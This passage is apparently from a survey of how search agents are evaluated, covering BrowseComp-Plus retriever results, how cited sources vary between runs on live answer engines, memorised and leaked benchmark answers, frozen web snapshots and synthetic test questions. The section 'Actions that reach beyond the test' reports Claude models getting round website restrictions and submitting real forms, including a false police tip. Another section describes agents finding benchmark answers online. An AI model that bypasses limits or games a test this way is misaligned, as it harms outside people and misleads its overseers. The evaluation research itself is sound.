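Chen and colleagues also skipped retrieval and gave the model every evidence document for each question. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.49% correctly, against 35.42% when it searched with the better retriever. Human annotators checked the failures and confirmed that the documents contained the answers, which is good evidence that the collection is complete. Qwen3-32B reached 83.25%, and in 50 of its failures the documents were too long for its input. The gap between the two models was 10 points with the evidence supplied and 25 points when they had to search for it.

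It is unclear how much of GPT-4.1's 58-point jump a perfect retriever alone would produce, because supplying the evidence changes several things at once. The model no longer has to decide what to search for or when to stop, it sees no distractors, and it gets whole documents instead of 512-token previews. The result does show that GPT-4.1 can usually work out the answer once it has the right documents.

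One of those changes, the fixed preview length, was tested separately. When GPT-4.1 could open a full document after seeing the preview, its accuracy with the embedding retriever rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, though it opened fewer than two documents per question. Qwen3-32B, with the same option, opened about one document for every four questions and gained only 1.33 points. The experimenters had fixed the preview length to save money, so the retriever comparison in the table holds for short previews and might change if agents could open full documents.

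### Results since August 2025

The scores in the table date from August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, gives the same headline figures. Tevatron, the open-source retrieval project that hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, has published more pairs of runs comparing the embedding retriever with BM25. The embedding retriever won all six pairs dated September to December 2025, by roughly 10 to 20 points. The best score in Tevatron's results file, which runs to February 2026, is 80.0%, from GPT-5-mini with the openJiuwen search system.

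Results in the same file suggest that naming the model and retriever may not be enough to identify "the agent" being tested. In August, gpt-oss-120B at its highest setting scored 29.16% with BM25. In December, the same model with the same retriever scored 43.61% and made 47 searches per question instead of 19. The column for the software around the model is blank in both rows, so the cause of the increase is unclear. The increase was about as large as the one from using the better retriever in August.

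*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) removed the retriever and let the agent search the stored files directly with the command-line tools programmers use to find text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 80.0% with direct file search, at a lower cost. However, the file-search agent ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which has its own prompting and memory management. Here too, the 11-point gain can't be attributed to direct file search alone.

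A simpler version of the agent supports the claim better. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4 nano scored 45% with the embedding retriever and 61% when it could only read files and search them for exact text. With a full command line it scored 73%, despite finding a smaller share of the gold documents (28.0% against 56.7%). Li and colleagues think the agent gains its advantage after it reaches a document, for example by checking an exact phrase or searching again for a name it has found there. Their analysis of Sonnet 4.6 fits this explanation. The file-search agent correctly answered 176 questions that the retrieval agent got wrong, and the retrieval agent had found at least one gold document for 142 of them.

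Running these agents is expensive, and many newer studies use only 100 of the 830 questions. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini scores 68% in one retrieval agent and 55% in another, but the agents differ in more than their retrievers. With 100 questions, each score also has a standard error of about 5 points.

Studies also differ in which judge they use. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* added a second judge out of concern that GPT-4.1 might not remain available, and *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes Qwen3-32B as the judge in the official procedure. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses GPT-4o, and *A New Role for Relevance* uses GPT-5.1. On the leaderboard, changing the judge raised GPT-5's score with the embedding retriever from 70.12% to 71.69%, but its gain from the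 swap changed only from 14.22 to 14.10 points. Differences measured under one judge seem safer to compare across studies than the scores themselves.

As agents improve, the retriever's effect may also shrink because there is less room for scores to rise. In July 2026, Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% on the original BrowseComp, with live web access. An agent that scored that well with BM25 could gain at most 9.2 points from a better retriever.

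### A collection nearly a hundred times larger

BrowseComp-Plus contains only 100,195 documents, a tiny fraction of the web. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues added pages from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text selected for educational content, which brought the total to 9,771,311. They describe the new collection as roughly ten times larger, but by their own counts it is 97.5 times larger, so the test was tougher than they claimed.

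Qwen3-Embedding-8B still found the most evidence, followed by ReasonIR (an embedding model trained for questions that need reasoning) and then BM25, but the gaps between them changed. With the full question as the query, the share of evidence documents that appeared in the first 100 results fell from 47.7% to 37.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and rose from 4.7% to 8.0% for BM25.

Chen and colleagues suggest that adding nine million irrelevant pages improves BM25 because BM25 estimates the rarity of words better in a larger collection. The original collection consists largely of pages that Google returned for these questions, so the questions' distinctive words are probably more common there than on the web. If so, the small collection hurts BM25 in particular.

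Only two agents took the end-to-end test, Qwen3-32B and Search-R1-32B, a model that its developers fine-tuned for search:

| Agent | Collection | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Original | 3.49 | 10.36 | 6.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | Enlarged | 5.42 | 7.11 | 1.69 |
| Search-R1-32B | Original | 3.86 | 10.36 | 6.50 |
| Search-R1-32B | Enlarged | 4.72 | 8.33 | 3.61 |

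For Qwen3-32B, the retriever's advantage shrank by three quarters to 1.69 points, or 14 of 830 questions. That is less than one and a half standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent. Chen and colleagues conclude that enlarging the collection doesn't change the ranking or the "effectiveness level" of retrievers and agents. The claim about ranking is fair for retrievers, but the claim about effectiveness level is hard to reconcile with the table.

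These are also the two weakest agents in the study. Both get nine in ten questions wrong and search fewer than twice per question, so their results don't show how the extra pages would affect GPT-5. GPT-5 might recover by searching more, and could then keep its full 14-point gain. Equally, BM25 might become good enough to close much of the gap.

Direct file search, which was not a contender in 2025, scales much worse with collection size. Li and colleagues enlarged the collection for a sample of 100 questions. At 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the agent needed more than twice as many tool calls. At 400,000, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 questions ended because the agent had used up its allowance. If the Sonnet 4.6 agent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost almost a third of its accuracy in a larger collection, as Qwen3-32B did, it would still score about 47%. The 80-to-69 win for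 file search therefore probably applies only to collections of around 100,000 documents, which is a reasonable size for a company's files but not for the web.

Other researchers have since built harder versions. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) adds 900,000 pages to make a collection of a million. *CORE* (2026) uses a version that matches the questions to ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens built without the benchmark in mind. That deals with the worry about a collection assembled around its own questions. However, this version requires another round of filtering, which keeps a question only if ClimbMix supports every step of its reasoning.

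The one direct comparison with live search is on the project page for *BrowseComp-Plus*, which reports that GPT-5 reaches 59.9% with Google's search service. On the fixed collection, it scores about 10 points higher with the embedding retriever and about 4 points lower with BM25. The comparison changes both the documents and the search engine, so it can't separate their effects. It does suggest that GPT-5's score of about 70% with the embedding retriever should not be taken as its success rate on such questions in actual use.

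### Whether better retrieval predicts better answers

Running a retriever alone takes far less compute than running a whole agent. If retrieval scores predicted the quality of the final answers, teams could skip most of the agent runs. Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested this with 15 retrieval set-ups, made from five first-stage retrievers, each used alone or with one of two rerankers. They connected every set-up to several systems that write long answers, and measured how many "nuggets" (single facts that a good answer should contain) each answer covered with a proper citation.

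They scored retrieval with several measures, including α-nDCG, a variant of nDCG that gives a document less credit for nuggets that a higher-ranked document has already supplied. The table shows the correlation between α-nDCG and nugget coverage across the 15 set-ups, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The first test set contains requests for reports based on foreign-language news, and the second contains shorter web questions.

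| Answer-writing system | How it searches | News reports | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher, one query | Once, with the user's request | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| GPT Researcher, three queries | Adds two queries of its own | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Bullet List | Writes ten queries | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| LangGraph | Repeatedly, to fill gaps it notices | 0.29 | Not run |

Samuel and colleagues conclude that retrieval scores are a reliable early indicator, which is a fair description of the top row, but in the bottom row the retriever's score is a poor guide. With LangGraph, plain BM25 (α-nDCG of 0.349) and a combination of three retrievers with a reranker (0.653) both led to a nugget coverage of exactly 0.490. A system that keeps rewriting its queries can work around a weak retriever, as GPT-5 did on BrowseComp-Plus, although here it didn't always benefit from a strong one.

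The correlations are imprecise because each is calculated from 15 set-ups that share many of their parts. Even if the set-ups were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.5 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.81, and −0.26 to 0.70 for the correlation of 0.29.

Predicting the result for a single topic is harder than comparing averages. For the news reports with GPT Researcher's single query, the topic-level correlation was 0.56. When Samuel and colleagues scored retrieval with ordinary relevance judgments instead of nuggets, it fell to 0.14, and for the other three systems it was about zero. Relevant articles can all contain the same information. This is a problem of construct validity, because the relevance score didn't measure the variety that a report writer needs.

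In a test with video, the correlation between retrieval score and coverage of the expected facts reversed, to −0.58. Adding a reranker improved the retrieval score of all five video retrievers, but in four of the five cases the written article covered fewer of the facts. The correlation may not mean much, because coverage was always between 86% and 91%. Still, a team choosing by retrieval score would have added a reranker without improving coverage.

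Xu, Long and colleagues (2025) varied the agent in *RAVine* and reached a more pessimistic view. They object to BrowseComp's puzzles because people usually ask looser questions and want fuller answers. Their benchmark has 84 questions from Bing's search logs, a fixed collection of 10.96 million web pages, and two tools, one to search and one to open a page. An LLM judge scores reports by the nuggets they cover. Each nugget is linked to its source pages, so the same marking also checks the citations.

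Across nine model configurations with a 32,000-token limit, LLaMA-3.1-8B found the largest share of relevant pages (8.8%) and covered 24.0% of the weighted nuggets. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode found the smallest share (5.0%) but had the best coverage (43.5%). Search scores therefore can't rank whole agents. The models also differ in how well they write, so these results don't show that finding fewer pages helps. Xu and colleagues also found that models performed inconsistently across two search indexes, the same kind of interaction as on BrowseComp-Plus.

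They attribute part of the mismatch to memory. In many runs, the agent found no page that assessors had marked as relevant but still covered some nuggets, presumably from what the model had learned in training. This accounted for more than half of some models' coverage. The estimate may be too high, because an unmarked page among the 10.96 million can still be useful. Better search was more clearly associated with better reports among runs that did find a marked page.

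### When the order of retrievers reverses

On BrowseComp-Plus, embedding retrievers beat BM25 with every agent. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found the opposite on scientific papers. (SAGE is unrelated to SAGEO Arena, a test environment for research on visibility in AI answers.) The SAGE benchmark has 1,200 questions in four fields, and each field has its own fixed collection of roughly 40,000 to 50,000 papers. Half the questions describe a particular paper for the agent to identify, and the rest ask for background reading on a research topic.

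Hu and colleagues tested one agent, DR Tulu, with different retrievers. With five results per search, DR Tulu identified the right paper 75.8% of the time using BM25, 46.9% using the embedding model gte-Qwen2-7B and 38.7% using ReasonIR. On the background-reading questions, BM25 and gte-Qwen2-7B performed about equally well.

Their main explanation is that DR Tulu writes its searches as strings of keywords, which suit BM25, whereas embedding models learn from natural sentences. That can't be the whole story, because they repeated the test with Search-R1-32B, which does write natural sentences, and BM25 still won. Since Search-R1-32B also appears in BrowseComp-Plus, the two studies together make an unusually direct comparison:

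| Search-R1-32B with | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | SAGE, identifying a paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3.86 | 34.97 |
| ReasonIR | 9.43 | 12.92 |

The winner changes even though the agent and both retrievers are nominally the same, so the cause must lie in the questions, the documents or the way each team prepared them.

Hu and colleagues point to the documents, which in their collection are about twice as long as in BrowseComp-Plus and have useful details scattered throughout. For 86.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions, the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document. Hu and colleagues add that Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-Embedding-8B index covered only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, whereas BM25 indexed the full text. Swapping one retriever for the other on BrowseComp-Plus therefore changed both the ranking method and the amount of text indexed. If answers tend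 to come early, indexing only the start of each document may help.

The questions probably matter too. A typical SAGE question names another paper and quotes the titles of works that both it and the target cite. Those titles appear word for word in the target's reference list, which suits a retriever that matches words. Removing the clues about related papers reduced DR Tulu's accuracy with BM25 by 24.6%, more than removing any other kind of clue, and reduced it by 16.0% with ReasonIR. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both retrievers the same portion of each paper to index, and then rewording the questions to remove the quoted titles.

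## Testing on the live web: change, leaked answers and side effects

A test on the live web gives a search agent the same pages, rankings and clutter that its users get. But the pages and rankings change between runs, the agent may find the test's answers online, and its actions can affect people outside the test.

### How much repeated answers differ

Most audits of answer engines send the same question more than once and compare the cited sources. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of sources that two lists share divided by the number of different sources in the two lists together:

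$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an engine cites five pages about cooked rice on Monday and five on Tuesday, and three are the same. The two lists contain seven different pages, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43, although 60% of Monday's pages came back. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) takes an overlap of 0.35 to mean that roughly 65% of sources change from one day to the next. But if the two lists are the same length, that overlap means that about half of the first day's sources return.

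Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. For each query, they recorded the ordinary results, the sources of the AI Overview (the generated summary that Google often shows above those results) and the sources that the model Gemini 2.5 Flash found. They ran a sample of 100 queries twice to measure repeatability. For *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries in July and August 2025 and again in September.

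Over 45 or 46 days in early 2026, Schulte and colleagues asked four engines 32 questions on subjects such as laptops and mobile contracts, sending them from Switzerland. They then repeated each question up to ten times in quick succession. In the table, the immediate repeats come from Grossman and colleagues, the repeats within 24 hours from Schulte and colleagues, and the repeats at a two-month interval from Kirsten and colleagues.

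| Engine | Time between runs | Average overlap of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Google, ordinary results | Immediate | 0.78 |
| Google AI Overviews | Immediate | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Immediate | 0.46 |
| Gemini | Up to 24 hours | 0.51 |
| Google AI Mode | Up to 24 hours | 0.32 |
| Perplexity | Up to 24 hours | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT | Up to 24 hours | 0.23 |
| Google, ordinary results | About two months | 0.45 |
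| Google AI Overviews | About two months | 0.18 |

Ordinary Google results also changed over the two months, as expected when pages come and go and Google updates its index. The lower figure for AI Overviews suggests that generated answers add further instability. Much of this added instability probably isn't momentary randomness, since two simultaneous Overviews had an overlap of 0.66, although that figure comes from different queries and a later date.

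A single day seems to make very little difference. Schulte and colleagues found average overlaps of 0.34 to 0.42 between consecutive days, depending on the subject, and 0.32 to 0.43 within 24 hours. They excluded answers without citations from the 24-hour calculation, but that should have raised those figures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) also attributes most of the variation to the engines, because the cited pages stayed largely the same while the citations appeared and disappeared.

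An engine can use different sources and still give much the same answer. Kirsten and colleagues found that the range of topics in the answers held fairly steady over two months. But 9% to 27% of answers to yes-or-no questions, depending on the engine, changed among yes, no and mixed within five minutes. This happened even with the models' randomness setting at zero wherever the engine allowed it. For example, Google's answer on whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes. A language model classified the answers, so some of these changes may be classification errors.

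Results also depend on how a researcher sends the question. In tests by Grossman and colleagues, the overlap between two AI Overviews fell from 0.66 to 0.55 when one request came from a phone and the other from a desktop computer. They also tried trivial edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's", and compared the sources using rank-biased overlap (RBO), which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of each list. The edits reduced RBO from 0.69 to 0.49 for AI Overviews and from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary results. RBO figures from different papers are hard to compare, however, because the measure has more than one version. In the version that Schulte and colleagues use, two identical lists of five sources score only 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41.

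*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) is the largest of these audits. They chose 200 questions that call for a list and sent each one 50 times to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from both Germany and the United States, collecting 60,000 responses within four days. Two answers to the same question, from the same engine and country, put a different item first 32% of the time. Some of this variation seems to arise after retrieval. Pairs of ChatGPT answers that came from the same search query and cited the same sites had an average rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings, though they may have drawn on different pages within those sites.

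### Why one run per question is not a measurement

Suppose an engine cites the food-storage page in half of its answers to a particular question. A single run produces either a citation or no citation, which says little about the rate. If the owner runs the question once before rewriting the page and once after, the two results will differ half the time even if the rewrite has no effect. The standard error of a citation rate p, estimated from n independent runs, is

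$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a page with a true rate of 0.5, it takes 25 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.10.

Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question for tracking brands and eight for tracking sources. They report that the standard error for a brand falls below 0.10 at seven runs. By the formula for the standard error of a proportion, that is true only of brands that appear in fewer than about 8% or more than about 92% of answers, so their figure is probably an average over many such brands.

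Martinez recommends repeating the question until the interval around the estimate is narrow enough for the purpose. *From Stochastic to Stable* (2026) applies a similar rule to rankings of cited sites for 30 combinations of platform and topic. In 27 of them, the ranking settled within 125 responses. In the other three, the sites' citation shares were too close together. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found the same pattern for first place in a list. When the most frequent first item led the next by at least 40 percentage points, eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough about half the time, and 25 runs only about three times in five.

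Averaging over many questions also reduces the noise, so one run per question is sometimes enough in a large benchmark. But detecting a small effect takes many questions. In the invented example of the rewritten page, citations over 200 questions fell from 40 to 35. If every question had the same chance of producing a citation, the difference between two such totals would have a standard error of about 8, so the owner couldn't distinguish the loss from chance. More questions would help, unless the engine changed between the two measurements and shifted all the results together. To guard against that, the owner could track similar pages that nobody had rewritten.

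Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that the stability of answers depended far more on the individual question than on its topic, the engine or the country. Answers to questions they had written themselves were also more stable than those to questions from existing datasets, so a team that tests only its own questions may underestimate how much answers vary.

### Questions the model can already answer

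A question doesn't test retrieval if the model can answer it from memory. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving models questions from three popular benchmarks without any documents. They then built new versions of the benchmarks with a procedure called SeedRG. SeedRG maps the chain of facts that leads to each answer, then replaces every name in the question, answer and documents with another of the same type, such as one composer with another. It rejects a new question if a model can answer it without documents in any of three attempts, or if the chain of facts has changed.

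For GPT-5, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Benchmark | Original, no documents | New names, no documents | Original, right documents | New names, right documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 43.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9 | 11.4 | 82.9 | 57.1 |
| QASC | 75.0 | 14.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

On the original QASC, perfect retrieval could raise GPT-5's score by only 18 points, so a good retriever and a mediocre one would produce similar scores. With the new names, perfect retrieval could raise the score by 71 points.

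The last two columns are a problem for Liu and colleagues' claim that SeedRG preserves the difficulty of the reasoning. Even with the right documents, GPT-5's accuracy on HotpotQA fell by almost half. GPT-5 may have been relying on memory to make sense of the original documents, or the replacements may have made the new documents confusing or inconsistent. In the second case, the new benchmark would partly measure how well a model handles such text.

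Much harder questions can leak as well. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without search tools, counting a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. A fixed document collection can't prevent this, because the answers are in the model. When the researchers removed all the supporting documents from BrowseComp-Plus and let the model search the rest, it scored only 8.0%. Searching the remaining documents apparently kept it from giving answers it could have given unaided.

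### Answers found online during the test

An agent searching the live web can also find a benchmark's answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this on six medical benchmarks. They mostly used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that records every search and page visit, and had another language model check whether the retrieved text contained both the question and its answer.

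The detector found leaked answers for 24% of questions on MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams that many revision sites have copied. The rate was 8% on the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and between 1% and 3% on the other four benchmarks. These rates are probably underestimates, since the detector missed about one in six leaked answers on the benchmark where people checked its recall.

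The agent benefited from the leaked answers it found. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time when it reached a leaked answer and 79% of the time one turn later. Turns without a provisional answer count as wrong, which exaggerates the jump. The effect on the overall score was much smaller, because the agent would have answered many of these questions correctly anyway. If it had done only as well on them as on questions where searches returned benchmark-related addresses but no leaked text, its score of 87.3% would have been about 2.5 points lower. This estimate assumes that the two groups were equally difficult.

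Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They seem to have calculated this by comparing the agent's overall score of 24.8% with its score of 20.8% on questions for which no benchmark-related web address turned up. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can have added at most 2 points to its overall score. The questions without benchmark-related addresses may have been harder.

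Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, visited pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a US medical licensing benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can't have helped its score much. The 97% could itself reflect answers learned in training.

An agent may also recognise that a question comes from a benchmark and start looking for the benchmark. Wang and colleagues treat search results from dataset hosts and exam sites as a sign of this, although an ordinary search for the question's wording could return the same sites. Limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't reliably prevent leaks. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources, found no leaked answers on MedQA but found them for 78% of questions on PubMedQA, which takes its questions from the medical papers that Valyu searches.

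### Actions that reach beyond the test

Reading a page rarely harms anyone, but agents can also submit forms. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms. US government agencies ran some of the sites. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

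In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) and other press coverage. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. While the suspension lasts, its internal tests of search agents have to use stored pages or simulated sites.

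### Frozen copies of the web

A frozen snapshot is a fixed collection of stored web pages, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built snapshots for two benchmarks by downloading each benchmark's reference sources and checking the downloads by hand. Each task runs in its own isolated environment. The agent can call its usual tools for up to 20 steps, but they return stored material, and its changes affect only that task's copy. Researchers could use a simulated form to count false police tips without sending any.

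A snapshot protects a benchmark against pages that vanish later. If a page disappeared before the download, the builders have to find an archived copy or a substitute, or drop the question, as BrowseComp-Plus did in many cases. They also can't store the result of every possible login or search form.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same models and surrounding software with live web access and with the snapshots. They used two benchmarks, the web-search part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and a set of research tasks from MultiAgentBench.

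| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Snapshot | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 | 34.5 |
| BFCL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 | 7.5 |
| MultiAgentBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3 | 33.3 | 7.0 |
| MultiAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 68.3 | 37.7 |

All four scores were higher with the snapshot, but by very different amounts, so the choice of setting also affects how the models compare. The gap between Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini is 4 points on the live web and 35 points on the snapshot.

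The agents' logs show that some of the losses on the live web came from trouble getting usable pages. Some reference pages were no longer available, some sites blocked automated visitors and returned empty or garbled text, and other pages came back full of advertising and menus. A person with an ordinary browser would have avoided some of these problems. A low score on the live web may therefore reflect the test's downloading tool more than the agent's ability, and it may not predict how well the agent would do in a product with better tools.

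Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the differences as the causal effect of a changing web, because the snapshots also changed which documents the agents could reach and how clean the text was. Qwen3-30B-A3B processed 127,000 tokens per task on the live web and only 17,000 with the snapshot. GPT-4o-mini processed about the same amount in both settings, so shorter text can't explain its 38-point gain. A snapshot made from reference sources also leaves out most of the irrelevant web, which makes the right page easier to find. But it can also penalize an agent that looks for a good source the benchmark's authors didn't use.

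A fairer comparison would save every page that several different agents visited in live runs, then rerun the tasks on the saved pages with the same text extraction. The remaining difference between live and saved-page scores would come mostly from changes in the web after the pages were saved and from pages that no agent had visited.

### How scores age

A snapshot makes a test repeatable, but its pages become less like the current web every month. LongEval, a shared task that the European evaluation conference CLEF has run since 2023, tests how well retrieval systems perform as the web changes. Its web-search data are queries and pages captured from the French search engine Qwant on successive dates. Participants run the same system on each capture, and the organisers compare its scores over time.

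A lower score doesn't by itself show that a system has aged. Suppose a retriever's nDCG drops from 0.40 in June to 0.36 in September. September's questions may be harder, or the later capture may contain fewer relevant pages. If BM25, which doesn't learn from training data, drops from 0.30 to 0.27 over the same period, both systems have lost 10% and there is little reason to think the retriever has aged. If BM25 stays at 0.30, the retriever has lost part of its advantage, perhaps because its training data no longer resembles what people ask.

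For search agents, scores on an old benchmark can also be too high because newer models have learned more of the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore uses 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the models scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their rankings on older benchmarks did not reliably predict their rankings on this one.

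Some of that drop may come from search tools covering recent and obscure pages poorly, rather than from agents being less able to rely on memory. The researchers argue that greater difficulty doesn't explain the drop, because human searchers needed similar effort on both benchmarks. But people and agents may not have had equally good access to the newest pages.

The new questions will age too, once developers train models on text from those 90 days. Replacing them every few months would keep the test fresh, but a change in scores between editions could then come from the agents or the questions. Running one unchanged agent on both editions would help separate the two, as running BM25 does for retrievers. This is feasible with an open model and stored software, but much harder with a commercial agent whose owner can update or withdraw it at any time.

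## Stand-ins for users: test questions, stateless sessions and judges

An offline benchmark has no users, so its builders use substitutes. A fixed list of questions replaces the ones people would have asked, a session with no history replaces one shaped by their past use of the system, and a judge's assessment replaces their own opinion of the results. These substitutes make systems easier to compare, but even a repeatable test can produce results that don't apply to the questions people actually ask.

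### Where the questions come from

The most direct source of test questions is a log of what people typed. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, used 94 questions that people had put to an internal assistant for Launchpad, a product of the software company Pega. An expert kept only the relevant and sensible ones, so even this sample is tidier than what the assistant received. Some of the remaining questions are vague, such as "What is a query in data connection?"

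Many benchmark builders choose a document first and then write a question that it answers, as in the first Cranfield collection. SQuAD contains more than 100,000 questions written by crowd workers, with answers taken directly from the text of Wikipedia articles. Marking takes little effort because the builders know the correct answer in advance. But every question then has an answer in the collection, and a writer who can see the passage may reuse its words, which helps a retriever that matches words.

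A language model can write such questions in minutes, but they may reflect knowledge that users lack, even when the model isn't shown a passage. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 100 search tasks. Each task has a short backstory, and crowd workers had written queries for it before seeing any results. In one, a friend is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. Someone who knows only that might search for the symptoms of mad cow disease in humans. A language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which includes medical terms that none of the crowd workers had used and that most people would learn only from the results.

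Ma and colleagues collected 77,004 queries from eight models and flagged 7.4% of the meaningful concepts as this kind of intrusion. Human reviewers accepted only about two thirds of the flagged concepts they checked, so the true share may be closer to 5%. The total also includes queries from prompts that deliberately showed the models material from relevant documents. Telling the models to avoid unsupported concepts didn't eliminate the problem, but selecting among the finished queries removed 99% of the flagged cases. These concepts explained less than 2% of the variation in evaluation results, so they make the queries less realistic without necessarily changing which system scores best.

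Most test collections also have just one query for each information need. Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, cite studies that found more than fifty wordings of a single need, and another study in which wording affected results more than the ranking method did. A retriever that does best on "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" might do worse on "rice from sunday ok?"

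### Whether synthetic questions give the same ranking

Van Elburg and colleagues tested whether synthetic questions would lead a team to the same choices as human ones. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a generator writes an answer from retrieved passages. Their human benchmarks were SQuAD, the Launchpad questions, 99 questions that people had asked a sales assistant, and ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers. For each benchmark, GPT-4o wrote 100 new questions and answers from documents in that benchmark's collection.

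In the first experiment, they kept the generator the same and compared four retriever settings, which passed on at most one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum similarity to the question. In the second, they fixed the retriever settings and compared five generators. They ranked the systems on eight measures and compared the human and synthetic rankings using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

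Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The averages over the eight measures were:

| Benchmark | Tau, retriever settings | Tau, generators |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| ASQA | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Launchpad | 0.66 | −0.07 |
| Sales | 0.56 | −0.33 |

Van Elburg and colleagues conclude that synthetic benchmarks can be reliable for tuning a retriever but not for choosing a generator. On the sales questions, for example, the synthetic benchmark exactly reversed the human ranking of generators on three measures of similarity to the reference answer, though only four generators were compared.

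The evidence for retriever tuning is weaker than it looks from the table, where the average tau is 0.60. Four settings form only six pairs. If the one-passage setting comes last on both benchmarks, three of those pairs agree, and a random order for the other three settings would still give an average tau of 0.5. Since more passages usually led to better scores on both kinds of benchmark, much of the agreement may come from the easy comparison between one passage and several.

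The proposed explanation for the difference is that synthetic questions are simpler and more specific. Generators differ in style, and those differences can matter more when a question is open-ended. All the retriever settings used the same generator, so style couldn't affect their ranking much. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the synthetic benchmark and was one of the generators being compared. Similarity to the reference answers can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use a reference answer.

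The human benchmarks for the Launchpad and sales questions may also be biased. Their reference answers are edited versions of an existing assistant's answers, so they may favour generators that write like that assistant. Because the benchmarks disagree, at least one would mislead a team choosing a generator, but the human one is not necessarily right.

Synthetic questions were also easier. All the systems did worse on the human benchmarks, most of which had questions that often needed more than one passage to answer. One passage was usually enough for the synthetic questions. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) also found that systems tended to score higher on synthetic queries, using a TREC collection with 51 real queries and 31 synthetic ones. The synthetic queries were longer. The effect on system rankings was smaller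 than on scores, so a synthetic benchmark seems safer for choosing between two retrievers than for predicting how often either will succeed.

### How many questions a ranking needs

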